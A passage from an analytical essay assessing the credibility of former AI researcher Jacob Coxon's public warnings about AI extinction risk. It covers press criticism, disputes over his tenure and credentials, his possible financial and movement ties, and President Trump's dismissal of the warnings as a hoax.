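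An executive who wants everyone to slow down but carries on until they do is behaving much as Coxon said people in the race behave. Someone who wanted credit for caution without giving anything up would behave the same way. Outsiders could tell the two apart if a company accepted a limit that it could not drop whenever a competitor moved ahead.

### No documents

Several journalists complained that Coxon had offered no proof. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted emails, screenshots or an example of leaders ignoring a warning sign. She quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that this would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed no non-public information about their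 practices.

Krietzberg is right that "whistleblower" is a poor description of Coxon, though much of the press used it, because he exposed no secret and mostly didn't claim to have one. His argument rests on incidents that the companies had disclosed and on beliefs that his colleagues then confirmed in public. Hubinger, for example, said that there is no plan, so a leaked email saying the same would have added little.

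The complaint is much stronger against the sentence "Neither company is acting responsibly," which is an accusation about conduct. An example would have helped, such as a test that a company skipped or a release that went ahead over staff objections. He apparently had none for Anthropic, since he told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His complaint to the Council about unchecked code was more specific, but it came four weeks later and still without documents. Confidentiality may explain why he didn't give more evidence, but the accusation still lacks it.

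Forlini, who didn't think Coxon had done more harm than good, thought the lack of detail might make it easier for other researchers to speak up without feeling obliged to prove everything they said.

### Four months at Anthropic

Reports differ on how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, repeated a claim that he had worked there for "about six weeks", or a few months at most. Coxon told Axios that he had worked there for four months. That is at least consistent with the rest of his account, in which he said that employees must stay six months for their equity to vest and that he left two months before then.

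Marcus, who does not want to promote Coxon's warning, objected to what he called lies about how long Coxon worked at OpenAI. He suspected that they came from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. He also thought it absurd to call Coxon an entry-level employee after more than two years on a technical team there. Huxiu notes that the system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI's account of how it tested that model, lists Coxon as an author. The card credits hundreds of people, so the listing confirms that he worked at OpenAI but does not show that he was important.

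Other coverage overstated his credentials. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) described him as a safety researcher who had spent three years "leading" pretraining at both companies. The date in the headline seems to come from Hubinger's ten-year estimate.

Coxon's four months at Anthropic were enough to learn how colleagues talk and how they use AI, but gave him little time to judge whether the company's safety work holds up under pressure, which may take several model releases. His criticism of OpenAI rests on much longer experience, although most headlines were about Anthropic.

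### Not a safety researcher

Coxon worked on making models more capable, so he is a weaker source than Hubinger or Marks on whether anyone can align those models. Readers can rely on Hubinger and Marks where all three agree, but Coxon has no specialist knowledge of alignment to support the claims that go further, such as the one about the end of 2027.

Coxon's job gave him one advantage as a witness. Safety researchers' funding and status depend partly on other people believing in the danger, so critics can easily discount their warnings, but someone who improves models for a living has the opposite incentive. Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI and who wrote the longest attack on Coxon's motives, concedes that Coxon "is the real thing technically". He mentions Coxon's silver medal for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad and says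 he would probably hire him for pretraining work if Coxon weren't a doomer.

### Did the warning help the companies?

Warning that AI might end the world can attract investors by making the technology sound powerful. Newton (2026), who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, accepts in *The AI safety vibe shift* that AI companies are flawed messengers on this subject, because critics can reasonably accuse them of marketing, shifting blame or seeking rules that suit them. The timing strengthened that suspicion. According to Nolan, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion and OpenAI reportedly at more than $1 trillion.

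Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is true, since he gave up his Anthropic shares, and Forlini thought this protected him from any charge of profiting from the company's listing. But Coxon still owns part of OpenAI, which may be about to go public too.

The content of the warning is a better defence. Saying that AI will soon be immensely powerful might well help to sell shares, but it would be odd to tell investors that nobody knows how to control it and that governments may have to ban further improvements. A ban would probably make Coxon's own OpenAI shares worth less. Companies may still benefit from talk of danger that never leads to binding rules, which is a good reason to judge them by the rules they accept.

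### Who was behind him?

Some critics on the right called Coxon a Democratic operative, but Marcus found no real evidence of this. Lichtenberg describes the political response as bipartisan. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", while Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

Goertzel makes a more substantial case about Coxon's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One wing of it gives priority to preventing human extinction, including by AI. Goertzel writes that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two of the movement's funds. In 2022 Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, a foundation that is one of the movement's main backers, according to the Capital Research Center's reading of its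 filings. Goertzel admits the exact figure is now "online gossip". Goertzel concludes that Coxon was worried about AI long before training any models.

If that is right, Coxon was already frightened when he arrived, and his resignation is weaker evidence that he saw something frightening than it would be from a researcher who had arrived unconcerned. He may just have run out of patience. He told TIME that no single discovery had prompted him to leave, so his departure is not a good reason to think he had seen a secret. But his earlier views don't make his arguments wrong, and they don't explain why Anthropic's own alignment lead agreed with him.

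The most damaging allegation concerns his honesty, and comes from a post by the news outlet Pirate Wires that was copied to the forum Free Republic (SmokingJoe, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*). Pirate Wires said Coxon had insisted he was not working with any third-party organisations, but its unnamed sources said that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety clients, was booking his interviews. Lambert, by contrast, thought Coxon had been "totally unaware" of what was coming.

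Getting help with many interview requests is not sinister. A false denial would matter more, because people have only Coxon's word for what executives say in private, though it would matter much less for the claims that Hubinger and Marks confirmed under their own names.

### Trump's "hoax"

On 14 September, President Trump dismissed as a hoax the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world and that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". "I am the Hoax Buster," he wrote on his social network, Truth Social, in a post reproduced in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He compared such fears to warnings about climate change, which he has also dismissed. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and saw efforts to limit the technology as part of a conspiracy.

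Trump also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026). *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (Kurtz, 2026) reports that the White House and some technology critics asked similar questions about motives. The question is fair, but a company that sincerely fears the race also has a reason to want rules that bind its rivals.

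Calling the warning a hoax implies that the people giving it know it is false. The evidence from insiders is strongest against that version of the charge. Hubinger had set out his worries for colleagues in an internal document nearly a year earlier, when there was no public panic to profit from, and Coxon gave up shares that he could have kept by waiting two months. Both could still be sincere but mistaken. To show that they were mistaken, Trump would have had to argue that AI will stay under control. His confidence that he is a sufficient guardrail doesn't explain how anyone would stop a system that its developers could not.
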